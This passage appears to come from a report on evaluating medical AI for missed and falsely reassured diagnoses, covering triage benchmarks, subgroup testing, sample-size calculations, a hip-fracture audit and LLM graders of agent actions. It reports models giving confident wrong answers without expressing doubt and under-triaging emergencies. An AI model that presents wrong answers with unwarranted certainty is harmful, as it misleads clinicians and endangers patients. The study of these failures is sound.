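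Interval cancers from another screening programme give an idea of how many of these anyone could have seen. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 46 women, knowing that each had later developed an interval cancer, and saw no sign of it in 19. The software had given 27 of the 46 women a raised score, but in 11 of them it had marked the wrong place. A test that counts flagged women without checking the location would count those 11 as detections, although a radiologist following the marks would have examined healthy tissue.

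## What language models miss in incomplete and unusual cases

Language models can use evidence that most risk scores ignore, such as a nurse's remark or a letter from another hospital. They can also wrongly conclude that a sick patient is well and explain that conclusion fluently. This happens when a model defaults to the most common explanation, treats a normal value as proof of health, mixes up the order of events, or uses results from the wrong hospital stay.

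### The commonest explanation

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, choosing continuations that its training has made likely. Text about nausea and tiredness probably goes on to mention a stomach infection far more often than a heart attack, so a model needs to give the evidence for a heart attack a lot of weight to suggest one instead.

The 74-year-old man with diabetes, nausea and a raised troponin shows why the likeliest explanation can be a poor basis for triage. Suppose 1,000 patients like him come to emergency departments and 30 of them are having a heart attack. Troponin is raised in 27 of the 30, and in 50 of the other 970 for other reasons, such as kidney disease. Before the result, the risk of a heart attack is 3%. After a raised result it is

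$$\frac{27}{27 + 50} \approx 35\%.$$

Most patients with a raised result aren't having a heart attack, so a model that plays down the result will usually be right. But a one-in-three risk of a heart attack calls for urgent heart tests, even if another cause is more likely.

### A value inside the reference range

Laboratories usually set a reference range to cover the middle 95% of results from healthy people, but a sick person's value can be inside that range and still be alarming. During an asthma attack, for example, patients breathe fast and exhale extra carbon dioxide, so the level in their blood should be low. A normal level can mean that the patient is tiring and may soon stop breathing adequately.

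A test result can also change significantly while staying within the normal range. If a small, elderly woman's creatinine rises from 0.5 to 1.0 mg/dL in two days, she probably has a kidney injury, although many laboratories would not flag the second value. A model that uses only the flag or the latest value cannot detect this rise.

Even a truly reassuring result seldom rules a disease out. Suppose 20% of a group of patients have an infection, and a blood test is normal in 40% of those with the infection and 95% of those without it. The risk after a normal result is

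$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.40}{0.20 \times 0.40 + 0.80 \times 0.95} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The normal result has halved the risk of infection, but a risk of about one in ten remains. If a model then writes "blood tests normal, infection excluded", it omits that remaining risk.

### The ChatGPT Health test

The best-known test of false reassurance concerns ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues published it in Nature Medicine in 2026 as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, cited in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. The main finding was that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it advised less urgent care than the patient needed.

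In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined the test and its released data. Clinicians had written 60 short cases in 30 pairs. Both cases in a pair gave symptoms and history, but only one gave measurements. Each case had 16 versions, for a total of 960 interactions. The versions differed in the patient's race and gender, whether there was a barrier to care, and whether the case included a remark that might sway the answer. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency department now. C meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

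Only four of the 60 cases had D as the sole correct answer, and they covered just two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (dangerously acidic blood caused by a lack of insulin). Each case had 16 versions, and 33 of the 64 answers (52%) were not urgent enough. Because this rate comes from only two illnesses, it can't be read as the miss rate for emergencies in general.

In the basic version of each case, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department for both ketoacidosis patients and for the asthma patient without measurements. For the asthma patient with measurements, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This single answer is weak evidence that the measurements were falsely reassuring, and other models showed the opposite pattern.

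Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the basic versions of all 60 cases through six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, these models under-triaged the patient in 8 of 48 emergency answers. All eight errors came from the 12 attempts at the asthma case without measurements. When the measurements were included, the models triaged the asthma patient correctly every time.

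The researchers also rewrote the cases in words a patient might use, keeping the facts the same, and changed how the models had to answer.

| Wording and form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged | Acceptable answers over all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter | 17% | 81.8% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 21% | 84.4% |

The high under-triage rate for free text depends on how the answers were scored. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage recommended same-day care. Two of the six tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the answers, and they placed this advice in the 24-to-48-hour category. 60% of free-text answers also included advice to seek more urgent care if certain signs were present. The test allowed only one message, so the patient could not reply as they could in a real conversation.

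This criticism makes the headline figure less reliable, but it doesn't show that the advice was safe. A patient whose asthma attack isn't responding to an inhaler may deteriorate within hours, so "see someone today" could still be too slow. The effect of the answer format also varied. In a separate experiment with the researchers' own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A hospital should therefore test a model in the format its patients or staff will use.

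Small additions to a case can also change a model's advice. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of each of the two emergencies without measurements, asthma and ketoacidosis. Claude Opus recommended it in only 7 of the asthma versions and 9 of the ketoacidosis versions, and it did worse particularly when the prompt contained the remark meant to sway it. The rewriting experiment tested a patient's everyday wording as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of typing errors or slang.

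The researchers couldn't retest ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region, and its makers may have changed it since the original test. The 52% figure therefore applies to one product at one time. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the decisive test for such products will be real triage, where he thinks human clinicians still have the advantage.

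### Early diagnosis and the answer with full data

Clinicians begin with a differential diagnosis, a list of illnesses that could explain the signs so far. The list should include a dangerous illness even if it is unlikely. Once the test results are in, the task is usually to name one illness that fits them, which is closer to an examination question. A model can do well at the end of a case even if it missed the right illness at the start, when the choice of tests depended on it. *Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), a Mass General Brigham study in JAMA Network Open, examines this gap between early and final diagnosis.

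In *ClinicalMC*, Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,804 English and 1,275 Chinese cases that follow patients from admission to discharge. The table gives F1 scores for the English cases. F1 combines the share of the model's diagnoses that were correct with the share of correct diagnoses that the model named, and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | Preliminary diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
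| GPT-5-mini | 31.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.7 | 93.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat | 27.7 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.5 | 82.2 |

Part of the improvement probably has little to do with reasoning, because for the final diagnosis the models received the whole course of the illness, including the doctors' assessments and treatments. A note such as "continue treatment for tuberculosis" reveals the diagnosis. A fairer comparison would add the later test results but withhold what doctors concluded from them, as in the rerun test.

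Hou and colleagues removed cases in which the patient died and, from the English set, also those in which the patient didn't improve, so illnesses that doctors recognised too late may be under-represented. Most of the models tested were small or already old, so their scores don't show how well current models form an early diagnosis.

### Real cases chosen to be difficult

*ClinEdge*, the benchmark introduced earlier, tests newer systems on harder cases. Each of its 32 real cases, most of them orthopaedic, contains something its clinicians expected to mislead a model, such as a hidden second injury or a history that contradicts the image. The seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, passed 47 of 224 attempts (21%), and none passed more than 8 of the 32 cases.

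The clinicians sorted the errors into 18 failure modes.

| Where the error arose | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Reading the image | Gross misreading; decisive findings left out; implants missed or invented; fine fractures missed; search stopped at the first injury |
| Choosing a diagnosis and treatment | Wrong diagnosis; wrong diagnosis and treatment together; wrong treatment after a correct or partial diagnosis; no specific procedure or implant named; two sides of the body treated alike despite different severity; poor choice between surgery and other care |
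| Combining image and history | False history accepted over the image; details of the case not taken into account |
| Consistency | Different answers on different dates; conflicting answers between systems; uneven quality; uneven depth of explanation |
| Question format | Different verdicts on the same case in multiple-choice and free-text form |

The failures most like false reassurance were answers that stopped too soon. On one hip X-ray, all seven systems missed a second fracture. An answer that correctly describes the first fracture looks complete, so a reader may have no reason to look for another. No system expressed doubt, asked for a better image or declined to answer in any case it failed.

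The systems also recommended too much testing and treatment. One case, described only in text, included symptoms that sounded alarming and gave a harmless explanation for them, but six of the seven systems still recommended tests for serious disease. They also tended to recommend surgery for patients who needed less treatment. Making a model more cautious in every case would worsen these errors and might not help it find the second fracture.

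Asking another model is a weak safeguard. In *ClinEdge*, pairs of systems both passed or both failed a case 74% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if their failures were unrelated. In 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. Some overlap is expected because a hard case is hard for every system, but matching answers can still give false confidence.

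No doctors took the test under the same conditions, so the pass rate can't show whether the systems did worse than people. The cases were also selected for difficulty, and the benchmark's creators may sell evaluations based on it. The systems were recent, but by October 2026 some of their makers had released newer models that the published results don't cover.

### Finding a problem without finding the right one

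A model can detect that something is wrong and still give poor advice. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 for others to run on their own computers. The model reviewed the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England for unsafe or missing medicines, and an experienced clinician judged its output.

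The model flagged all 206 patients who needed action and correctly passed 59 of the 71 who didn't. But it identified every problem and proposed a correct remedy for only 71 of the 206. Including the 59 correct passes, 130 of its 277 outputs (46.9%) were fully correct. For 28 patients, it listed only real problems but missed others. A pharmacist might have assumed those lists were complete.

The perfect detection rate is also less secure than it looks. The clinician judged each patient while looking at the model's output and may have overlooked problems that the model left out. The model's answers varied too. When the researchers ran it ten times on each patient, those it had first flagged were flagged again 96.4% of the time. For the 206 patients who needed action, that implies

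$$206 \times (1 - 0.964) \approx 7$$

missed on an average rerun.

Normand and colleagues traced 178 failures to five causes.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when the facts were uncertain | 51 | Advised withholding methotrexate without asking the specialist who managed it |
| Guideline applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Advised a frail woman of 80 to restart four heart medicines |
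| Misunderstanding of NHS practice | 30 | Mistook two tablet strengths, prescribed together to make one dose, for a duplicate |
| Factual error | 25 | Stated that a heart medicine contained a different drug |
| Unsafe order of steps | 23 | Advised stopping a drug at once that needed gradual reduction |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors, so giving the model a drug reference book would not fix most of them. Some of the others occurred because the record contained codes but no free-text notes. A model can't account for a patient's wish to avoid treatment if nobody recorded it in a form the model receives. By the definitions used here, those cases fall between timing and interpretive failures, because the evidence existed but never reached the model.

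A clinician judged that 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or mild harm if staff had followed the advice unchecked. One failure, a recommendation to stop a drug that controlled the patient's heart rate, could have caused severe harm. The researchers also tested three other models that hospitals can run themselves, and all scored lower. They didn't test proprietary models or any released later, so the 46.9% figure applies only to one 2025 model.

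### Long records and the order of events

The order of events can change the meaning of every result in a record. Suppose a patient's potassium was 6.4 on Monday and 4.5 on Tuesday, after treatment. A model that reverses the two results would indicate a new emergency in a patient who has recovered. If the potassium had instead risen from 4.5 to 6.4, the same mistake would make a patient who needs treatment now appear to have recovered.

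Multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, is a demanding test of this skill because treatment can last many years. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, used records from a Munich hospital with a median of 55 documents per patient. They asked 469 questions about 100 patients. Some questions needed a single fact, and others required the model to compare treatments and results over several years. Two cancer specialists answered each question independently, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements.

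The researchers again used gpt-oss-120b, but in a system that let it plan its search, look up documents by date and type, and search again if it found too little. Over repeated runs, its answers agreed with the specialists' 79.6% of the time. When the model was instead given as much of the record as would fit, agreement was only 75.8%, so having more text evidently didn't guarantee that the model would use it. For the ten patients with the longest records, agreement was 75.3% with the search system and 61.8% without it, but that comparison is uncertain because there were so few patients.

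The haematologist then classified the errors from one run of the system.

| | Share of all questions | Clinically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 57 of 469 (12.2%) | 33 of 57 (58%) |
| Disagreements between specialists | 64 of 469 (13.6%) | 12 of 64 (19%) |

The system made errors about as often as the specialists disagreed, but its errors were three times as likely to matter to the patient's care. Specialists often differed over wording or a borderline judgement, and comparing overall rates doesn't show this difference in severity. The comparison may also favour the system, because the researchers counted the specialists' disagreements before they were resolved but judged the system against the resolved answers.

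The system made clinically significant errors about as often on simple questions as on complex ones, with rates of 7.0% on single-fact questions, 6.7% on questions that involved several dates or sources, and 7.8% on the most complex questions. Errors on simple questions usually occurred because the system failed to retrieve the right document, while on complex questions it tended to have the evidence but combine it wrongly. Better search would fix only the retrieval errors, which an investigator can identify by checking which documents the system retrieved.

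The hospital's privacy rules prevented Moll and colleagues from testing the leading proprietary models. They tried five others, and the planned search helped less with the two that had performed better without it. Newer models might therefore narrow the gap, but the study can't show by how much.

### Results from the wrong hospital stay

A model can also draw a false conclusion from a real result that belongs to another episode of care, such as an earlier admission. Suppose a woman had a normal heart scan during a stay for pneumonia in January. She returns in April with breathlessness, and a new scan shows that her heart is pumping weakly. The scan files carry her patient number but no admission number. If a model attaches the January scan to the April stay, it may write in the discharge summary that her heart function is normal. A doctor who checks that statement will find a real scan of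 the right patient that supports it, and may not notice the date.

In *ClinLens*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models keep such episodes apart. They built 126 data-analysis tasks from hospital records, notes, heart tracings, chest X-rays and heart scans. Each task named a patient and a period, and the model had to write and run a program to answer a question. They checked both the final answer and the intermediate files, which showed whose data the model had used and from which stay.

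The widely quoted figure of 5.8% is the share of 1,010 software runs that passed the check for the right episode. The runs covered 101 of the tasks, each attempted by ten combinations of a model (GPT-5.6-Luna or Gemini-3.7-Flash) and a working method. Of these runs, 932 produced complete files and 899 of those also had the right patient, but only 59 went on to pass the episode check. The errors the researchers inspected included linking a heart scan to the wrong neighbouring event and attaching one chest X-ray to more than one admission.

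The steep fall at this step may partly reflect strict rules for linking records. The researchers report that episode errors were the most frequent failure under their procedure, and they had chosen tasks that earlier systems found difficult. The figure is more useful as evidence that linking records is a weak point than as an estimate of how often a hospital's system would choose the wrong stay.

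A correct final answer didn't show that a model had used the right stay. 55 answers were correct even though their runs had failed the episode check. These answers seem to come from one type of admission task. When the same models guessed without seeing any data, they got 16% to 19% of the admission tasks right and none of the others, so some of the 55 answers were probably easy to guess.

The best system tested in *ClinLens*, GPT-5.6-Sol using OpenAI's Codex programming tool, gave the right answer in 54.0% of tasks and passed every check in 29.4%. Zhu and colleagues left this system out of the breakdown by step, so the 5.8% doesn't apply to it.

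In the rerun test, a wrong-stay error counts as interpretive, because the April scan was in the record all along and the model may well pick the January one again when rerun. But a hospital can partly prevent this error by changing the data, which is not true of most interpretive failures. Before the model reads the scans and results, software can label each one with an admission number, leaving the number blank when the link is uncertain. The model then has to choose a stay only for the unlinked items, which staff can check by hand.

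## Building a test for unusual presentations

Because of hidden stratification, a system can miss most cases of an unusual form of a disease and still score well for the disease as a whole. To reveal this, testers list the dangerous ways in which each disease can look ordinary and collect a group of cases for each. They set the highest miss rate they will accept for each group before running the system, then report each group's results separately.

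### Listing how a disease can look ordinary

Clinicians who treat a disease can usually name several misleading forms of it, but they tend to remember the dramatic ones. Hospitals can find others by looking at past missed diagnoses, which turn up among patients who went home and came back within days, and in autopsy reports, complaints and legal claims. UCSF CODEX's *Primer 2*, a university guide to diagnostic error, reviews methods for detecting and monitoring missed diagnoses. The table shows how a list of misleading forms might begin.

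| Disease | How it can look ordinary | Where to find cases |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Nausea and tiredness without chest pain | Patients sent home who returned with a raised troponin |
| Sepsis | Confusion with a normal or low temperature | Transfers to intensive care with no fever on the chart |
| Collapsed lung | A thin rim of air and no chest drain | X-rays from before the drain went in |
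| Breast cancer | A plain density without spikes or calcium specks | Earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers |

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how each step of a process could fail and what would follow. As in the scheme for faulty predictions described earlier, auditors combine ratings for severity, frequency and the chance of going unnoticed into one number that ranks the risks. Liu and colleagues warn against reading that number as a measure of safety. It can understate the danger of failures on unusual presentations, because they are rare. If severity and frequency each run from 1 to 4 and the auditor multiplies them, a rare failure that could kill scores 4, the same as a harmless one that happens several times a day. Testers should therefore keep every potentially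 fatal failure on the list, however rare it is.

The people building the test need to define each group before they see any of the system's answers. Otherwise, "unusual" may come to mean whatever the system got wrong. Hospital databases rarely have a code for a heart attack without chest pain, so someone usually has to read charts or images to label the cases.

The acceptable miss rate depends on who reviews the case after the software. Software that misses 20% of cases of an unusual form of a disease may still be useful if a radiologist reads every image anyway, but even 5% may be too high if the software issues reports without human review. Clinicians' own miss rate for the same form, where known, is a useful comparison.

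### How many cases a group needs

Suppose a system misses a share $p$ of the cases in one group. The chance that it finds all of $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which such a clean result would happen only one time in 20:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no misses in 60 cases, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3/60, or 5% (4.9% without the approximation). Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 cases with no misses.

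Cases of a rare form are slow to accumulate. If 1% of patients have the disease and 5% of those have the unusual form, 60 cases require

$$\frac{60}{0.01 \times 0.05} = 120{,}000$$

consecutive patients. An emergency department that sees 200 people a day would need about 20 months. Even then it would have 60 cases only on average, and to be 95% sure of reaching 60 it would have to include about 147,000 patients. The calculation also assumes that somebody eventually diagnoses every case, which is least likely for the presentations that look most ordinary.

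Each miss raises the number of cases needed to support the same claim.

| Misses | Cases needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Consecutive patients needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 118,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 186,000 |
| 2 | 124 | 248,000 |
| 3 | 153 | 306,000 |

Testers have to choose a row in advance. If they start with 59 cases, find one miss and then add 34 more cases, they have given the system a second chance, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The smallest test, which allows no misses, also often fails good systems. A system that truly misses 2% of cases has only a 30% chance of passing it, but a 63% chance of passing the 153-case test, which allows three misses.

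Testing many groups raises the risk that at least one will pass by luck. If ten groups each have a true miss rate of exactly 5%, the chance of this is about 40%. To reduce it, testers need a stricter bound for each group, which requires more cases.

The next table gives invented results for software that looks for a collapsed lung on X-rays, with a limit of 5% for every group.

| Group | Cases | Missed | Miss rate | 95% upper bound | Result |
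|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear edge of collapsed lung | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% | Pass |
| Partial collapse in a scarred lung | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% | Pass |
| Thin rim of air at the top | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 14.6% | Fail |
| Patient X-rayed lying down | 12 | 0 | 0% | 22.1% | Too few cases |
| All | 532 | 16 | 3.0% | 4.5% | |

The software would pass on the total, but it failed on thin rims. It missed none of the 12 patients lying down, though so few cases can't show how well it does on that group. A hospital could approve it for the groups it passed on, but only if staff can recognise those groups before they see the software's answer.

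### Ways to avoid 120,000 patients

Few testers can wait for enough consecutive patients. Each shortcut gives up some of what a consecutive series would show.

| Method | What it can show | What it can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched set, with extra unusual cases picked from archives | Miss rate among recognised cases | How common the form is, how many alerts are false, and how the system does on cases nobody ever diagnosed |
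| Pooling cases from several hospitals | Average miss rate across them | Whether the system is safe at any one of them |
| Altered cases, with one detail of a real record changed | Whether that detail changes the answer | How often real patients look like this |
| Synthetic cases, written or generated from scratch | Behaviour in situations too rare to collect | Performance on real patients |

Enriched sets can also make a test too easy. If the unusual cases come from a referral hospital and the healthy ones from a local clinic, the system may be telling the two apart by scanner instead of by disease. Liu and colleagues plot brain scans from four collections and find that, before correction, the scans differ most by the site where they were made. Testers should take the healthy comparison cases from the same places as the sick ones.

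With pooled data, the 3/n rule applies again to each hospital. Ten hospitals that contribute six cases each can together support "below 5%". A hospital with six cases and no misses can rule out only a miss rate above 39%. (The approximation would give 50%, because it works poorly for small numbers.)

Altered cases work well for paired comparisons because the original and altered versions differ in one known way. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to test whether language models notice mistakes in clinical notes. Each exam question was turned into two notes, one containing the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The mistakes fell into ten types developed with clinicians, such as a misread laboratory value or the wrong drug. Two clinicians then reviewed every note. They found wrong labels in 7.5% of the English test set, mostly confusions between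 two neighbouring types, and problems in about 12% of the Arabic notes. Errors that change the right answer matter most, because if 4% of a test's answers are wrong, a perfect system will appear to miss about 4% of cases, however many cases the test includes.

The quality of synthetic cases depends on the program that generates them. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), which tests whether language models refer patients who need urgent attention, draws its patients from a public synthetic dataset with 49 possible conditions. *MedSafe-Dx* reports that the dataset sometimes pairs conditions with findings no clinician would expect, such as coughed-up blood with an ordinary sore throat. It also reports that a program with no medical knowledge could name the condition in 97.5% of cases by looking up the most similar patient in the public data. A model trained on that data could do the same.

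The benchmark's labels were also a problem. In its first version, a case needed escalation if any of the three most likely diagnoses was severe (Van Oyen and Mirza-Haq, *MedSafe-Dx (v0)*, 2026). According to Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx publication tables (v0)*, this rule made 156 of 250 cases urgent, 76 of them only because of the second or third diagnosis. A later audit compared the labels of 142 cases with a reference that two language models had written from the medical literature, and 37 disagreed. Of these, 25 disagreed because the dataset gives each condition a single severity. For example, a patient on a blood thinner with anaemia and black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, was labelled "benign" because most anaemia is benign. A test for unusual presentations can't use such labels, because it concerns patients who differ from the average for their disease.

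### The audit of a hip-fracture detector

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) give a good example of this method in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. They audited software they had built to detect fractures at the top of the thigh bone on X-rays. They had trained it on 45,786 hip images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia.

The auditors first wrote down the software's intended use, which was to read X-rays of emergency patients. A positive result would lead to admission under the orthopaedic surgeons. In the failure mode analysis, they then scored each risk from 1 to 4 for severity and for frequency. They left out the usual third score, for how likely staff were to notice the failure, because most of the failures on the list would have been hard for staff to notice.

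The main test used 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without. The researchers determined which hips were fractured by combining reports, later scans and surgical records over at least six months. The software had an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, an error rate of 2.5%.

The auditors then turned to the subgroups they had defined in advance. Age and sex were already in the data, but a radiologist had to label each fracture's position and displacement (how far the broken ends had moved apart).

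| Group | AUROC of the radiologists | AUROC of the software | Number in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients over 80 | 0.967 | 0.988 | 225 |
| Fractures with severe displacement | 0.946 | 1.000 | 74 |
| Fractures with moderate displacement | 0.990 | 1.000 | 56 |
| Fractures with mild displacement | 0.969 | 0.998 | 61 |
| Subtle fractures | 0.982 | 0.964 | 9 |

The radiologists did better than the software only on the nine subtle fractures. If the audit had stopped there, the software would have looked safe.

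A radiologist then examined all ten errors and noticed that several involved bones that were already abnormal. The team went back through the 400 images and found six hips that had either a severely deformed joint or Paget's disease, which distorts the structure of bone. The software was wrong on three of the six, missing two fractures and raising its only false alarm. The team could not have seen this group's 50% error rate from the overall rate of 2.5%.

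With six cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues present the result as a lead to follow up. Three of the 200 fractures were in abnormal bones, so finding 60 such cases would take about 4,000 fractures, most of those in the hospital's archive for 2005 to 2015. Several hospitals would have to pool their cases.

The model also missed a fracture so displaced that a person would find it easy to spot. Its AUROC for moderate and severe displacement was still 1.000, which is possible because AUROC measures only ranking. The fracture may have scored higher than every healthy hip and still fallen below the alert threshold of 0.62. Tests of unusual groups should therefore count misses at the threshold the hospital will use. To look for a cause, the auditors used heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence the score. The maps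 usually highlighted the inner edge of the bone and seldom the outer edge, even where the outer edge was plainly broken. The model may have missed this fracture because the displaced pieces happened to form a smooth inner curve, but heat maps are unreliable and this was one image.

On 81 images from a second hospital, Stanford, the AUROC was still 0.980, but at the same threshold of 0.62, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, so the software missed ten of 40 fractures. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 brought sensitivity back to about 97%, with a specificity of 87.8%. The researchers chose the new threshold after seeing the results, so it would need to be tested on new images. They concluded that the software was unusable at Stanford without such an adjustment, a problem that was not apparent from either AUROC.

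### Abstention and unfamiliar inputs

When a system fails the test for a group of cases, one option is to let it abstain, which means passing a case to a person without giving a verdict. The hip software had a simple form of this: it could recognise and set aside hips with metal implants, which it had never been trained to read. In the Adelaide archive, this removed 18,981 of 69,344 hip images, so people would still have to read more than a quarter of the images unaided.

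A more general system can abstain when its score is neither high nor low, for example between 0.2 and 0.8. It can also abstain when an image is unlike its training data. One common measure of unfamiliarity is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)},$$

where $x$ is the list of features the model has measured in the image, $\mu$ their average over the training images, and $\Sigma$ a table of how the features vary together. The system passes the image to a person if $d$ exceeds a set limit. The choice of limit is partly arbitrary, and Liu and colleagues note that medical data are so complex that it can be difficult to say which cases lie outside the training data at all.

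The table applies both rules to three invented images, with a limit of 3 for $d$.

| Image | Score | $d$ | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray of the wrong body part | 0.03 | 9.1 | Abstains because the image is unfamiliar |
| Faint but typical tumour | 0.45 | 1.8 | Abstains because the score is uncertain |
| Tumour that resembles healthy tissue | 0.02 | 1.1 | Reports "normal" |

Both rules fail on the last image. The model detects none of the features it associates with cancer, so it gives a confident low score. The image also resembles thousands of healthy ones from training, so it doesn't look unfamiliar. Detection of unfamiliar inputs works best on images that look strange, so it is poorly suited to the dangerous presentations on the testers' list, which were included because they look ordinary.

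Language models have the same weakness. In *ClinEdge*, no system expressed doubt in any case it failed. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Case Breakdown Analysis*, which covers the benchmark's first version, classifies 4.8% of GPT-4.1's answers and 2.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's as overconfident and wrong. If clinicians checked only the answers that a model marked as uncertain, they would miss these errors.

Testers should count abstentions separately from correct answers. Suppose a system flags 30 of 60 unusual cases, abstains on 20 and calls ten normal. If the people who review the 20 abstentions recognise every case, they and the system together miss ten of the 60, or 17%. If the reviewers recognise only 16, the total missed rises to 14, or 23%. The test also needs a limit on how many healthy patients the system may send for review, because a system that abstained on everybody would miss no cases itself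 but would be useless.

The scores of the unusual cases the model called normal show whether abstention could help. If most lie just below the lower limit of the abstention range, the hospital can widen the range to include them. If they lie near zero, widening it that far would also send nearly every healthy patient for human review, so only a better model or independent human reading will reduce the misses.

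### Missed disease and needless escalation

Any system can miss fewer sick people by escalating more healthy ones. Cortico measured both errors for 20 language models. Each model read 900 short summaries of patients' symptoms and history, like those a family doctor might have after questioning a patient but before any examination or tests. For each one, the model listed up to five diagnoses and could flag one as concerning. A flag meant the doctor should do more than routine care at that visit, such as arrange a scan or a same-day referral. Of the summaries, 640 pointed to a possible dangerous condition and 260 did not.

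The table gives the measured rates for five of the models. The last two columns apply them to an imagined practice in which 20 of every 1,000 patients have a serious condition.

| Model | Serious cases missed | Benign cases escalated | Missed per 1,000 patients | Needlessly escalated per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% | 0.4 | 271 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% | 0.4 | 396 |
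| GLM-5.3 | 10.2% | 23.5% | 2.0 | 230 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% | 3.0 | 166 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% | 9.9 | 68 |

A better model can reduce both missed serious cases and unnecessary escalations. Claude Opus 5.5 missed about as few serious cases as the older GPT-5.2 and escalated far fewer benign ones. Among the other models, those that missed fewer cases escalated more. If the practice chose Opus over Haiku, it would avoid 2.6 misses per 1,000 patients but make about 106 more escalations, or 40 for each miss avoided. Many clinicians would accept that for a possible heart attack, but they might not for a condition that can safely wait a week.

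The benchmark's ranking weights a miss seven times as heavily as a needless escalation. Cortico took this ratio from the error rates commonly accepted in triage systems, about 5% of serious cases missed and 35% of benign ones escalated, and calls it provisional. The ratio makes sense only because the benchmark gives serious and benign cases equal weight overall. If it were applied to the 1,000 patients in the imagined practice, Llama would rank first despite missing half of the serious cases. A hospital that counts errors patient by patient needs to choose its own ratio, probably a different one for each disease.

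Low overall miss rates again hid poor performance on one type of case. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra missed about 2% of serious cases, but each missed 11 of the 25 pancreatic cancers. Those cancers made up most of each model's misses.

The benchmark has fixed pass criteria, but it also shows the temptation to remove cases that cause a failure. When Cortico checked its labelling rules on 250 new cases, the rules failed three criteria, mainly because of one group of benign cases whose only sign of danger was in the dataset's list of possible diagnoses. The company removed that group and drew another 250 cases, on which the rules passed five of six criteria. It reports this openly, but the second result doesn't show whether the rules work for the removed group. In an earlier audit, 27.0% of model answers were unsafe according to the reference on the cases the benchmark excludes, compared with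 14.8% on those it keeps. The published miss rates are therefore probably too low for ambiguous patients.

Small samples were also misleading about the effect of telling a model what the doctor suspected. Cortico gave seven models every case a second time, with an added line saying that the doctor had a harmless diagnosis in mind. In the second sample of 250 cases, three models seemed to do better with the added line. Over the full 900 cases, no model showed a significant change after correction for the number of comparisons.

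The ranking deserves some caution too. Three of the four top models helped to draft the labelling rules or write the reference for checking them, and a review by clinicians was still under way in October 2026. Van Oyen (2026), the company's chief executive, discloses in *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem* that the company sells software that does this kind of triage and that its assistant for clinicians runs on one of the ranked models.

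### Language models as graders

A test with many groups produces thousands of answers, and developers increasingly use a second language model to grade them. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested such graders on the work of AI agents, language models that can look up results and place orders, in a simulated hospital record. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies with one clinical error each. Six models that anyone can download and run then judged the originals and the copies without labels showing which was which.

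The main measure was how much more often a grader objected to the faulty copy than to its correct original:

$$\Delta = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{correct}).$$

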